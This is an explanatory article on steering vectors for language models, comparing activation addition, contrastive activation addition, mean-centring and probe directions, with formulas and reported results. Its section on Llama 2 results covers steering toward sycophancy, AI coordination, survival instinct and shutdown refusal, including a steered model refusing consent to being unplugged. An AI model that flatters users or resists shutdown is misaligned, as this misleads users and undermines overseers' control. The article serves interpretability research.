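# Steering vectors: how the methods that share the name differ, and how reliably they work

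## What a steering vector is and what must be chosen to make one

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights, which are set in training, don't change, so removing the vector restores the original behaviour. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a vector for love, and the model instead continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Other vectors change the language of the answer, make a model refuse requests, or make it flatter the user.

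The field around this technique has several names. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses "representation engineering", which it defines as techniques that alter a model's internal representations to control how the model behaves with respect to some concept. A concept can be a behaviour, a task, a fact or a personality trait. "Activation steering" and "activation engineering" mean roughly the same, although the survey's term also includes methods that edit the weights. "Representation engineering" comes from the title of a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, but many comparisons use the abbreviation RepE for one particular method from that paper.

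### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. The lists for all the tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in GPT-2-XL.

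Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the list at "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words before. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. What matters for steering is that neither part overwrites the list. Both add their results to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

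This running total is the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that the layers keep updating. The numbers in it at a given layer and token position are called activations, or often the hidden state. Researchers also use "activations" for the outputs of smaller parts, such as a single attention head. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

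Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so anything added at one layer carries forward to all later layers. Akar (2026) writes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that this property makes steering possible.

### The basic operation

Nearly all the methods that go by the name share one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position. The steering vector v has the same number of entries as h, so αv is added to h entry by entry. The coefficient α, which some papers write as c or λ, is a number that sets how strongly to steer, and a negative α steers away from the concept. The next layer then runs as usual on h′ instead of h.

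Turner and colleagues illustrate steering with a simplified example in which the residual stream is a single number. Just before layer 6, the prompt "I love dogs" has the value 20 at the token "I". In a separate run, the word "wedding" has the value 36 at the same layer. Steering with a coefficient of 1 adds 36 to 20, and the model continues from 56. In GPT-2-XL, the same step takes 1,600 additions because the residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide.

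The vector is constant in that every prompt gets the same one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) applies the definition to image generators, where the "steering vectors" for one model total 288,768 numbers. Which of these numbers apply depends on how far the image has progressed, not on the prompt.

It is a little surprising that this works, since adding values to roughly chosen places in memory would make most computer programs produce rubbish, as Turner and colleagues remark. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. An older observation about word embeddings suggests the same, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But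 the hypothesis is unproven, and Wehner and colleagues list rivals in which concepts lie on circles or curved surfaces. The formula works only if a fairly strong version of the linear hypothesis holds, in which one direction works for a wide range of inputs.

### Building the vector and applying it

The formula doesn't specify how to obtain v, which must be built before steering begins. Usually, a researcher runs the model on example texts, records its activations, and computes one vector from them. The stored vector is then added to the residual stream on each new prompt. Wehner and colleagues call these two stages representation identification and representation control.

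A researcher can change how a steering vector is built without changing how it is added to the model, or the reverse. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares four ways of building a vector and uses identical code to add each one. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) divide the building stage into three choices: what text the model reads, which recorded activations to keep, and how to turn them into a vector.

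### The choices

Someone who wants a steering vector has seven things to settle. Four of them belong to the building stage.

The first choice is which example texts to use. They can be single words, sentences, or hundreds of questions with answers, taken from an existing dataset, written by hand, or generated by another model. Many methods use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the target concept and, ideally, in nothing else. Unpaired sets are easier to collect, but they also differ in other ways, such as topic or length, and the vector includes those differences too.

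The read position, which is the layer and token at which to record, must also be chosen. "The last token" is often an imprecise description because chat models wrap the user's text in a template of extra markers. The number of markers differs between models, so the best token to read can differ too, as Akar notes. Akar's vector for answering in German comes from the second-to-last token of each example. Other researchers average over every token in the text.

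The next step is to turn the recordings into one vector. Most methods subtract one recording from the other in a single pair, average many such differences, or take a direction from a trained classifier or from principal components.

The fourth choice is how to scale the vector. A researcher may keep v at the length it was computed with or rescale it to a standard length. Only the product αv enters the formula, so doubling v and halving α changes nothing. A coefficient of 5 therefore means little to a reader who does not know the length of v.

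Applying the vector requires three more choices. One is the write position, which is the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector. It need not match the read position. Some methods add the vector at every token the model generates, and others add it only at the last token of the prompt. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering at every step tends to be stronger but also does more damage to output quality.

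The coefficient must also be chosen for each setting, even when the length of v is known. Activations vary greatly in size between layers and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* points out that a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one place and overwhelming at another, so it sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) used a coefficient of 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small to steer stories towards a new genre, but 3 at layer 25 of Meta's Llama-2 7B for a fantasy vector.

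The last choice is how to measure success. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues counted wedding-related words in the output. Ye and colleagues had a second language model judge each output, and counted a success only if the output showed the target behaviour and was still normal, readable text. A vector so strong that the model repeats "wedding" endlessly would score well on the word count but fail the second test because the text would not be normal or readable.

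Ye and colleagues varied only which activations were used to compute a steering vector, keeping the methods for computing and applying it fixed. They tested three models, with targets that ranged from mentioning cats to refusing requests. The average success rate was 0.48 when the activations came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 0.20 when they were averaged over all the tokens of a finished answer that displayed it. The researchers searched over layers and strengths in each condition and kept the top score, so a poorly chosen layer or strength does not explain the gap. They also observe that papers often treat such choices as details of the set-up.

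There are also no agreed defaults for these choices. Wehner and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons and found it "unclear" which prompt format works best, which token to read, and which way of modifying the activations to use. They attribute much of this uncertainty to a shortage of unbiased comparisons.

### Two vectors for love

Two people can use the same subtraction formula to make a steering vector but choose different inputs. Turner and colleagues built their "love minus hate" vector from the two words "Love" and "Hate". Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a method that works without an opposite, so they used a large sample of ordinary text in place of "Hate".

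| Choice | Turner and colleagues | Jorgensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts | The words "Love" and "Hate" | Loving texts written by GPT-3.5, and a sample of ordinary training text |
| Read position | Layer 6, each token of the short prompt | One layer, all tokens of all texts |
| Combining | One recording minus the other, token by token | Average of the loving texts minus average of the ordinary ones |
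| Scaling | Length left as it came out | Length left as it came out |
| Write position | Layer 6, from the start of the user's prompt | One layer, final token only |
| Coefficient | 5 | Whatever gave the least toxic text in a search |
| Test of success | A person picks the most striking of three continuations | Classifiers score sentiment and toxicity |

The right-hand column describes an experiment in which GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. (Turner and colleagues also ran classifier tests of their "Love" minus "Hate" vector on other models.) Jorgensen and colleagues compared that vector with their own, which did better on both sentiment and toxicity. They also tried the average of the loving texts with nothing subtracted, and it did worse than the version with the subtraction, so the examples alone did not decide the result. The ranking deserves some caution because the experiment used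 one small model and was run by the inventors of the winning method. There is less doubt that the two vectors behaved differently.

The columns differ in every row except scaling. A third person could scale the vector differently too, by setting its length to one and making the strength depend on the size of each activation, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does. All three people could accurately describe their different methods as steering a model with a love vector.

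### An older use of the name

Turner and colleagues credit the phrase "steering vector" to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who used a different method from these recipes in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They took a target sentence and a random vector, added the vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, and adjusted it by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, until the model gave the sentence the highest probability they could reach. They used no contrast pairs and did not subtract recorded activations. Each sentence needed its own vector, and a vector succeeded if it made the model reproduce that sentence.

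By that measure it worked almost perfectly in 2022, but only when the vector was added in the right place. On a scale where 100 means the model reproduced the target exactly, vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 scored 100. Vectors added at the embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored 7.

Subramani and colleagues did subtract vectors at a later step. They averaged the vectors they had found for 100 positive restaurant reviews and those for 100 negative ones, then used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at a coefficient of 1, but at 1.5 "very bland" became "very tasty". This resembles the later methods that average over many pairs, but those methods use activations that the model produced while reading, rather than vectors that an optimiser had fitted to reproduce sentences.

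*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the history of steering vectors from these fitted vectors to the single "Love" and "Hate" pair, and then to averages over larger datasets. That history seems right, but the procedure for making the vector changed at each step while the name stayed the same. The name has only ever implied that a vector is added to the model's activations.

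If the seven choices make little difference, results from different papers can be pooled to judge whether steering works. But if they make a large difference, a success or failure with one vector may tell us very little about another with the same label.

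## Activation addition from a single pair of prompts

Subramani and colleagues had to run gradient descent for every vector. Activation addition, or ActAdd, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead takes a model's activations on two short prompts and subtracts one set from the other. One prompt expresses the property the user wants more of, and the other expresses its opposite or nothing in particular.

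### The algorithm

The user chooses the two prompts, a layer and a coefficient. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt on the right, usually with spaces, until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every token, just before the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
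4. Multiply the differences by the coefficient.
5. Run the model on the user's own prompt as far as the same layer, add the scaled differences to its opening positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

For each position i that the two example prompts cover, this amounts to

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the recorded activations at position i of the first and second prompt, and hᵢ is the activation at the same position of the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues call α the "injection coefficient".

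The addition could also start further into the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues found that later positions gave stronger steering but that changing the last one reliably broke the syntax, so they started at the front in the experiments they report. ActAdd adds nothing directly to the tokens the model generates, and affects them only because attention carries information forward from the altered positions.

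### The wedding vector

A co-author has posted the text of a later version of the paper as *activation addition*. Its running example steers GPT-2-XL towards weddings, with "weddings" as the first prompt, a single space as the second, layer 16 and a coefficient of 1. The software places an end-of-text marker before every text, so each prompt has two positions, 0 and 1. Both prompts have the same marker at position 0, and attention there can't use later positions, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. At position 1, the first prompt has "weddings" and the second has a space, and the difference between their activations is the wedding vector.

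On the prompt "I love dogs", ActAdd therefore changes only the activation at "I". From layer 16 onwards, attention can carry the wedding signal to "love" and "dogs".

Turner and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Adding the vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value on wedding-related sentences and to 0.994 on unrelated ones. The token "bride" became about five times as likely on average.

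Adding the vector has a different effect from typing "weddings" into the prompt. Turner and colleagues also ran the unmodified model with the word placed before each sentence. This helped almost as much as the vector on wedding-related text (0.890) but raised perplexity on everything else by 13%.

A second test of the same suspicion gives weaker evidence. Turner and colleagues took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The output became barely angrier, if at all, whereas the normal layer-20 vector had made it extremely abusive. But activations in GPT-2-XL are much smaller at the start than at layer 20, so the embedding difference was also much smaller than the normal vector, which may explain its weak effect.

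### Longer prompts give a sequence of vectors

With one-word prompts, only one position has a non-zero difference, and it is natural to speak of "the" steering vector. With longer prompts ActAdd produces a separate vector for each position. Another wedding example subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly", at layer 20 with a coefficient of 4. If each word is one token, the positions line up like this:

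| Position | First prompt | Second prompt | User's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (marker) | (marker) | (marker) |
| 1 | I | I | I |
| 2 | talk | do | went |
| 3 | about | not | up |
| 4 | weddings | talk | to |
| 5 | constantly | about | my |
| 6 | (space) | weddings | friend |
| 7 | (space) | constantly | and |

The first two differences are zero, and the other six are all different vectors. The words "do not" shift the rest of the second prompt by two places, so the subtraction takes the activation for "talk" from the one for "weddings" at position 4, and the activation for "weddings" from the one for a space at position 6. Each activation also reflects the words before it, so each difference depends on more than the two words at that position. Still, the vector added at "friend" may well point away from weddings.

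The steering still worked at least some of the time. Two of the three steered continuations that Turner and colleagues printed were about weddings, and both echoed the wording of the example prompts, as in "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot in this book". Turner and colleagues found it mysterious that word-level information was still present at layer 20. The alignment at least explains why the subtraction didn't remove that information, because the shared words were at different positions and could not cancel.

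Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompting a model with an instruction changes its activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and that popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. They trained small models to estimate a separate steering coefficient for each token from the activations, and these outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. ActAdd also acts unevenly across tokens, but its two example prompts set the pattern regardless of what the user types.

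### Which layer works best

Turner and colleagues tried the wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, the output turned to weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering. The model dates from 2019, and weddings may have been a favourable topic. In a later test on a range of topics, with one-word prompts and a coefficient of 2, steering raised relevance, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by 5 to 25%. The two tests scored success differently, so the gap between their results is only weak evidence that weddings were a favourable topic.

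The vector already worked at the first layer, and it grew more effective up to layer 6, then became less effective. Oddly, *activation addition* also states that the middle layers are the most effective place to intervene, "as expected from past work". Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through GPT-2-XL, though it was the middle of the smaller model that Subramani and colleagues used.

The statement might hold for other concepts. Turner and colleagues added their anger vector at layer 20 and a conspiracy-theory vector at layer 23, and they suggest that more abstract concepts need later layers. The evidence for this is thin, because they chose layers by a simple search that usually ran from 6 to 24 and left the upper half of the network mostly unexamined. For their toxicity and sentiment tests on Llama-3, which has 32 layers in its 8B size, they used layer 6 again. Someone trying ActAdd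 on a new model should probably include early layers in the search rather than start from the middle because of that statement.

### How the paper changed

The paper went through several versions that differ in substance. The first, from 2023, was about GPT-2-XL, and most of its evidence was striking continuations. Turner and colleagues disclosed that they tried various prompt pairs, kept 11 of 12 promising vectors, and showed the best of three outputs for each.

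Later versions of the paper added other models, including Meta's OPT and first Llama. On OPT, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, a drop of about a sixth. In a 2024 revision, which also covered Llama-3, Turner and colleagues claimed the best results to date on reducing toxicity and turning negative text positive.

They then withdrew the claim. The version of *Activation Addition* for the ICLR 2025 conference contains new tests on Llama-3 (version 3.1 in the main text, but the original in a table caption). The strongest competing method in those tests was language model arithmetic with a classifier, which combines the outputs of several models.

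| Test on Llama-3 8B | Unsteered | ActAdd | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, standard prompts (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity, posts from the forum /pol/ (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Negative reviews continued positively (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |

ActAdd beat a plain written prompt on the reviews, where prompting scored 0.246, but it made the text less fluent everywhere. On the forum posts, it raised the perplexity of the output from 19.3 to 48.0, a large loss of fluency for a 6% reduction in toxicity. The strongest competing method's output had a perplexity of 18.7. In the early abstract, ActAdd controlled the output while "preserving performance on off-target tasks". The later abstract has "sometimes preserving" instead.

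Other work often describes ActAdd as it appeared in the first version of its paper. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the best-known successor, describes the method as "only tested on GPT-2-XL". That description is now out of date, and the inventors have also dropped their claim of state-of-the-art results.

The same work also criticises ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and for not being robust to different prompts. These two criticisms have held up better. When Turner and colleagues repeated five of their GPT-2-XL demonstrations on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, three failed: the anger vector, one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one meant to stop it talking about people getting hurt. However, they reused the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, so those settings may have caused the failures, rather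 than the prompt pairs.

### Is one pair enough?

A single pair of prompts is attractive because it is quick to set up. ActAdd needs no training, no gradients and no labelled data beyond the two prompts. Turner and colleagues found most of their pairs within minutes, and a user who dislikes a result can change a word and try again. ActAdd slows the model down as it runs, but the slowdown didn't grow with model size in their tests, which went up to 2.7 billion parameters. The user still has to search for the prompts, the layer and the coefficient, and Turner and colleagues concede that this makes the method less convenient than writing a prompt.

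The objection is that two prompts never differ in the target concept alone. The recorded difference can be written as

d = s + e

where s is the part due to the concept and e is everything else that happens to distinguish the two texts. Take the pair for moving the Eiffel Tower, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". It is unusually tidy, since every position cancels except the last. But Rome is a city and France is a country, so the vector includes that difference as well. Raising the coefficient doesn't help, because it multiplies e along with s.

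Averaging over many pairs helps if the accidents vary from pair to pair. If they are independent, averaging n pairs keeps s and shrinks the typical size of e by a factor of √n, so 100 pairs would reduce it to a tenth. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* gives essentially this reason for using hundreds of pairs. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples on two Llama models, starting from one, and found diminishing returns at around 80. This is roughly what one would expect if extra pairs mostly cancelled noise.

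Turner and colleagues provide some evidence of how much harm e does in practice. They added random vectors to GPT-2-XL, scaled to the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, the output looked no different from normal. At a coefficient of 10, the strength at which the anger vector works, the output changed noticeably but was still about as coherent as before. So the model can stay coherent despite a good deal of random noise, which may be why such crude vectors work at all.

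The model has learned to represent and use the incidental differences in a prompt pair, such as that between a city and a country, or the wording "talk about weddings", which turned up in the steered text. A test with random vectors therefore can't show that such differences don't affect the model's output.

It is also hard to tell why a vector failed. Turner and colleagues contrast an ineffective vector, "Love" minus a space, with a successful one, "Love" minus "Hate". But they used the first at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3 and the second at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5, so the change of second prompt may not explain the different results. They also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL talk in French and didn't find one. The cause could have been the pairs they tried, the settings or the model.

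Testing a single pair of prompts can quickly show that a concept can be steered, but failure with one pair is weak evidence that the concept can't be.

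## Mean-difference vectors from many contrast pairs

The usual remedy for the accidents of a single pair is to average over many pairs. Let h⁺ᵢ be the activation on the positive text of pair i, and h⁻ᵢ the activation on the negative text, both recorded at the same read position. For n pairs, the mean difference is

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

A sum of differences is also a difference of sums, so averaging each side first gives the same vector:

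v = (1/n) Σ h⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σ h⁻ᵢ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations on the positive and negative texts. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two forms agree when the pairs are matched and carry equal weight. A missing partner breaks the equality. Suppose activations are single numbers and two pairs have the values (5, 3) and (9, 7). Both formulas give 2. If the 7 goes missing, the average of the pair differences is still 2, because only the first pair is complete, but the difference of the averages is 7 − 3 = 4. The extra 2 appears because the second pair has larger values and now counts only in the positive average, so it is unrelated to the concept.

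The equality also means that shuffling which examples are paired leaves the vector unchanged. Pairing therefore helps only by ensuring that both averages cover the same material.

### How CAA builds and applies the vector

The best-known method of this kind is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Panickssery and five co-authors introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The 2024 conference version lists the first author as Nina Rimsky, so other papers often cite it under that name.

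CAA uses questions with two possible answers. One question, from a dataset on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The positive prompt is the question followed by the letter A, and the negative prompt is the same question followed by the letter B, so the two prompts differ in a single token.

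The read position is that letter. Alex Turner, a co-author of both ActAdd and CAA, explains in a blog post that the aim was to read the activations when the model is "ready to explain" its decision. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue after the letter. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two views the model agrees with. After the letter for the user's view, the model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", and after the other letter it wrote that many spiritual paths can lead to fulfilment.

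Panickssery and colleagues build each vector from 290 to 1,000 pairs, depending on the behaviour. They average the activation differences at one layer and rescale the vectors to a common length across behaviours. They then add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so CAA, unlike ActAdd, acts directly on each token of the answer. Building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

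### Results on Llama 2

The original tests, from 2023, used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are now several generations old. They covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each behaviour had 50 held-out questions in the same two-option format, and the score was the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

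The table gives results at layer 13 without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour, model and test | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, 13B, two-option | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy, 13B, two-option | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, 7B, two-option | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy, 7B, open-ended | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
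| Refusal, 7B, two-option | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, 7B, open-ended | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

In the 13B model, every behaviour except sycophancy moved as intended. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the corrigibility vector raised it further to 0.93.

Adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers slightly less likely. Yet Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA can "consistently steer" the two-option results for all tested behaviours. That is true if the score at +1 is compared with the score at −1, as in their layer search, but not if it is compared with the unsteered model's score, which is what matters to someone who adds the vector to get more of the behaviour. The drop was 0.03 on 50 questions, which could be noise. It recurs in the smaller model and under both system prompts they tried, but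 these repeats aren't independent because they use the same test questions.

The results are almost the reverse for open-ended answers. The same sycophancy vector more than doubled the sycophancy rating in the 7B model, while the refusal vector, which was effective on two-option questions, did nothing. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, reran the public CAA vectors for three behaviours on both Llama 2 models. Three language models served as judges, and human raters checked a sample. The sycophancy vector lowered the log-probability of the sycophantic option relative to the other by 0.48, but raised the open-ended rating by 1.11 points. Refusal again rose on two-option questions without a detectable change in open-ended answers, and hallucination rose on both tests. A vector can therefore work in either format and fail in the other, so a two-option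 score is a poor substitute for reading what the steered model writes.

The names of the vectors need checking too. Adding the "survival instinct" vector made Llama 2 reply "Please feel free to unplug me", and subtracting it made the model refuse to consent. The rating instructions also assign the highest scores to answers that accept shutdown, so the vector's direction is the opposite of what its name suggests. In the blog post, Turner instead lists a vector for "shutdown acceptance" and warns that a vector called "corrigibility" may not produce the kind of corrigibility its makers had in mind.

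To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13B model on a sample of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, which they converted to two options per question. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the various vectors added or subtracted, that average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

### What pairing is supposed to cancel

Panickssery and colleagues argue that changing only the answer, while the rest of the prompt stays constant, isolates the target behaviour and cancels other variables. A simple model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose the activations in pair i are

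h⁺ᵢ = qᵢ + s + e⁺ᵢ

h⁻ᵢ = qᵢ + e⁻ᵢ

where qᵢ is the contribution of the shared question, and s and the e terms stand, as before, for the concept and everything else. Subtraction removes qᵢ completely, however unusual the question.

Averaging shrinks the random part of e⁺ᵢ − e⁻ᵢ, but not a difference that points the same way every time. If m is the average of these remaining differences, the vector approaches

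v → s + m

as the number of pairs grows. More pairs give a more precise estimate of s + m, which is no closer to s. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists common sources of m: the positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or the framing of the task. If every honest answer in a dataset is longer than its dishonest partner, the honesty vector will contain length as well, whether it comes from ten pairs or ten thousand.

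The model also assumes that the contributions are additive. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that in the ideal case, where each positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. In a real language model, the activation at the answer depends on the question and the answer together, so qᵢ may differ slightly between the two sides of a pair.

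### When the answer letter is part of the difference

CAA's format is a hard test of this argument. A single-token difference rules out differences in length and wording, but that token is A or B, and the model has to represent which one it is. Let ℓ be the difference between the activations for "A" and "B" that has nothing to do with what the options mean. A pair whose positive answer is A contributes s + ℓ, and a pair whose positive answer is B contributes s − ℓ. If A is the positive answer in a share p of the pairs, the average is roughly

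v ≈ s + (2p − 1)ℓ

When A is always the positive answer, all of ℓ stays in the vector, which then steers partly towards writing "A". At p = 0.75 half of ℓ stays, and at p = 0.5 it cancels out. A test set with the same imbalance would not reveal the problem, because a vector that only favours "A" would score well on it.

The recorded activations encode the answer letter (A or B). When Panickssery and colleagues projected them onto two dimensions, the points always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. The paper does not report whether A and B were the positive answer equally often in the training pairs.

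Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced how often "A" and "B" stood for the positive answer, to avoid extracting a vector for the difference between the letters. They still found that the effect of steering often depended on which letter stood for the positive answer, and that the favoured letter differed between datasets. Balancing can remove the average letter difference from the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector under both letter assignments.

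Gao and colleagues tested what happens without balancing. Their main dataset asks whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and they recorded activations just before the model produced its answer letter. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector for "expected" should now favour whichever letter means expected, whereas one for the letter C should still favour C.

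Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors mostly steered towards the letters rather than the meanings. With the original assignment, steering shifted the log-probability of the target answer, relative to the opposing one, by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13. The shift towards the right meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was negative in two of the five cases, which means that steering pushed the model away from the intended meaning.

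The letter did not always dominate. In a fuller version of the test, which also changed the symbols and the order of the options, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On average, the four models also did so with a different dataset, of everyday moral judgements. The choice of layer may partly explain this. The main test added vectors about three-quarters of the way through the network, and when Gao and colleagues repeated it at the halfway point, meaning mattered slightly more than the letter. The moral-judgement test used layers near the middle in three of the four models. CAA's original layers, 13 to 15, come before the middle of both Llama 2 models, so the letter may have affected its results less than the main test suggests. However, CAA takes its activations at the letter itself, where the letter's trace is presumably strongest.

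### Mean-centring

The love vector that Jorgensen and colleagues built without an opposite is an example of mean-centring, the method they proposed in 2023. It also suits concepts such as a fantasy story, whose opposite is hard to name. The formula is

v = μ(target texts) − μ(general text)

The subtraction matters because all activations share an offset b, whatever the text is about. If each activation on the target texts is f + b + noise, where f represents the target behaviour, the average over many texts approaches f + b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves roughly f.

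Jorgensen and colleagues showed the offset with 200 short stories in each of three genres, all written by GPT-3.5. They averaged GPT-2-XL's activations at layer 29 for each genre and looked up the words each average pointed to most strongly. Fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same top five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction vector to "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "triumph". When they added a centred fantasy vector to Llama-2 7B, a story about a boy kicking a football turned into one about a magical fairy in the garden.

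They also tested centring on function vectors, which are average activations over examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding one should make the model perform the task without seeing examples. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help, so the offset may not fully explain why centring works.

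*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same idea to build vectors for concepts such as "Jupiter", subtracting the average activation over 100 baseline words.

An ordinary mean difference has already lost the offset, because b is in both averages and cancels. What mean-centring changes is the meaning of the vector, as a little algebra shows:

μ(love) − μ(hate) = [μ(love) − μ(general)] − [μ(hate) − μ(general)]

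The vector built from opposites is the centred love vector minus the centred hate vector. Adding it pushes the model towards love and away from hate. Features that loving and hateful texts share, such as strong emotion, cancel out in the subtraction, but the centred love vector keeps them if they are less common in general text, as strong emotion is.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the two kinds of comparison bipolar and unipolar. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" is bipolar, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" is unipolar. With a negative coefficient, the bipolar vector should make a review hostile, while the unipolar one might only make it neutral. General text is a less precise reference than either the hostile or the neutral sentence because it contains some praise and some hostility along with everything else.

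Mean-centring also lacks the protection that pairing gives against unrelated differences between the two sets of texts. GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts that Jorgensen and colleagues used, and their general sample came from web pages, so their love vector probably contains some of GPT-3.5's style too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures how much such a mismatch can matter, using a variant that subtracts the average over all the concepts in the dataset. With a natural mix of topics, this variant beat the plain mean difference on three models. In a small experiment on ten concepts, about 90% of the examples then came from one group of topics. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the vector pointed mostly in the direction of the topic. Removing that direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, so the topic was almost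 certainly the cause.

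## Directions from probes and principal components

A mean difference depends only on two averages, while probes and principal components also depend on how individual activations scatter around those averages. A probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. It has one weight for each entry of the activation, so a researcher can add the list of weights to the model's activations like any other steering vector. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Both methods can start from the same recordings as CAA and produce quite different vectors.

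### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

A high score means the concept is probably present. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. The score rises fastest in the direction of the weight vector w, so adding w to an activation raises the score efficiently. But the probe isn't part of the model, and a higher score doesn't necessarily change the text the model writes.

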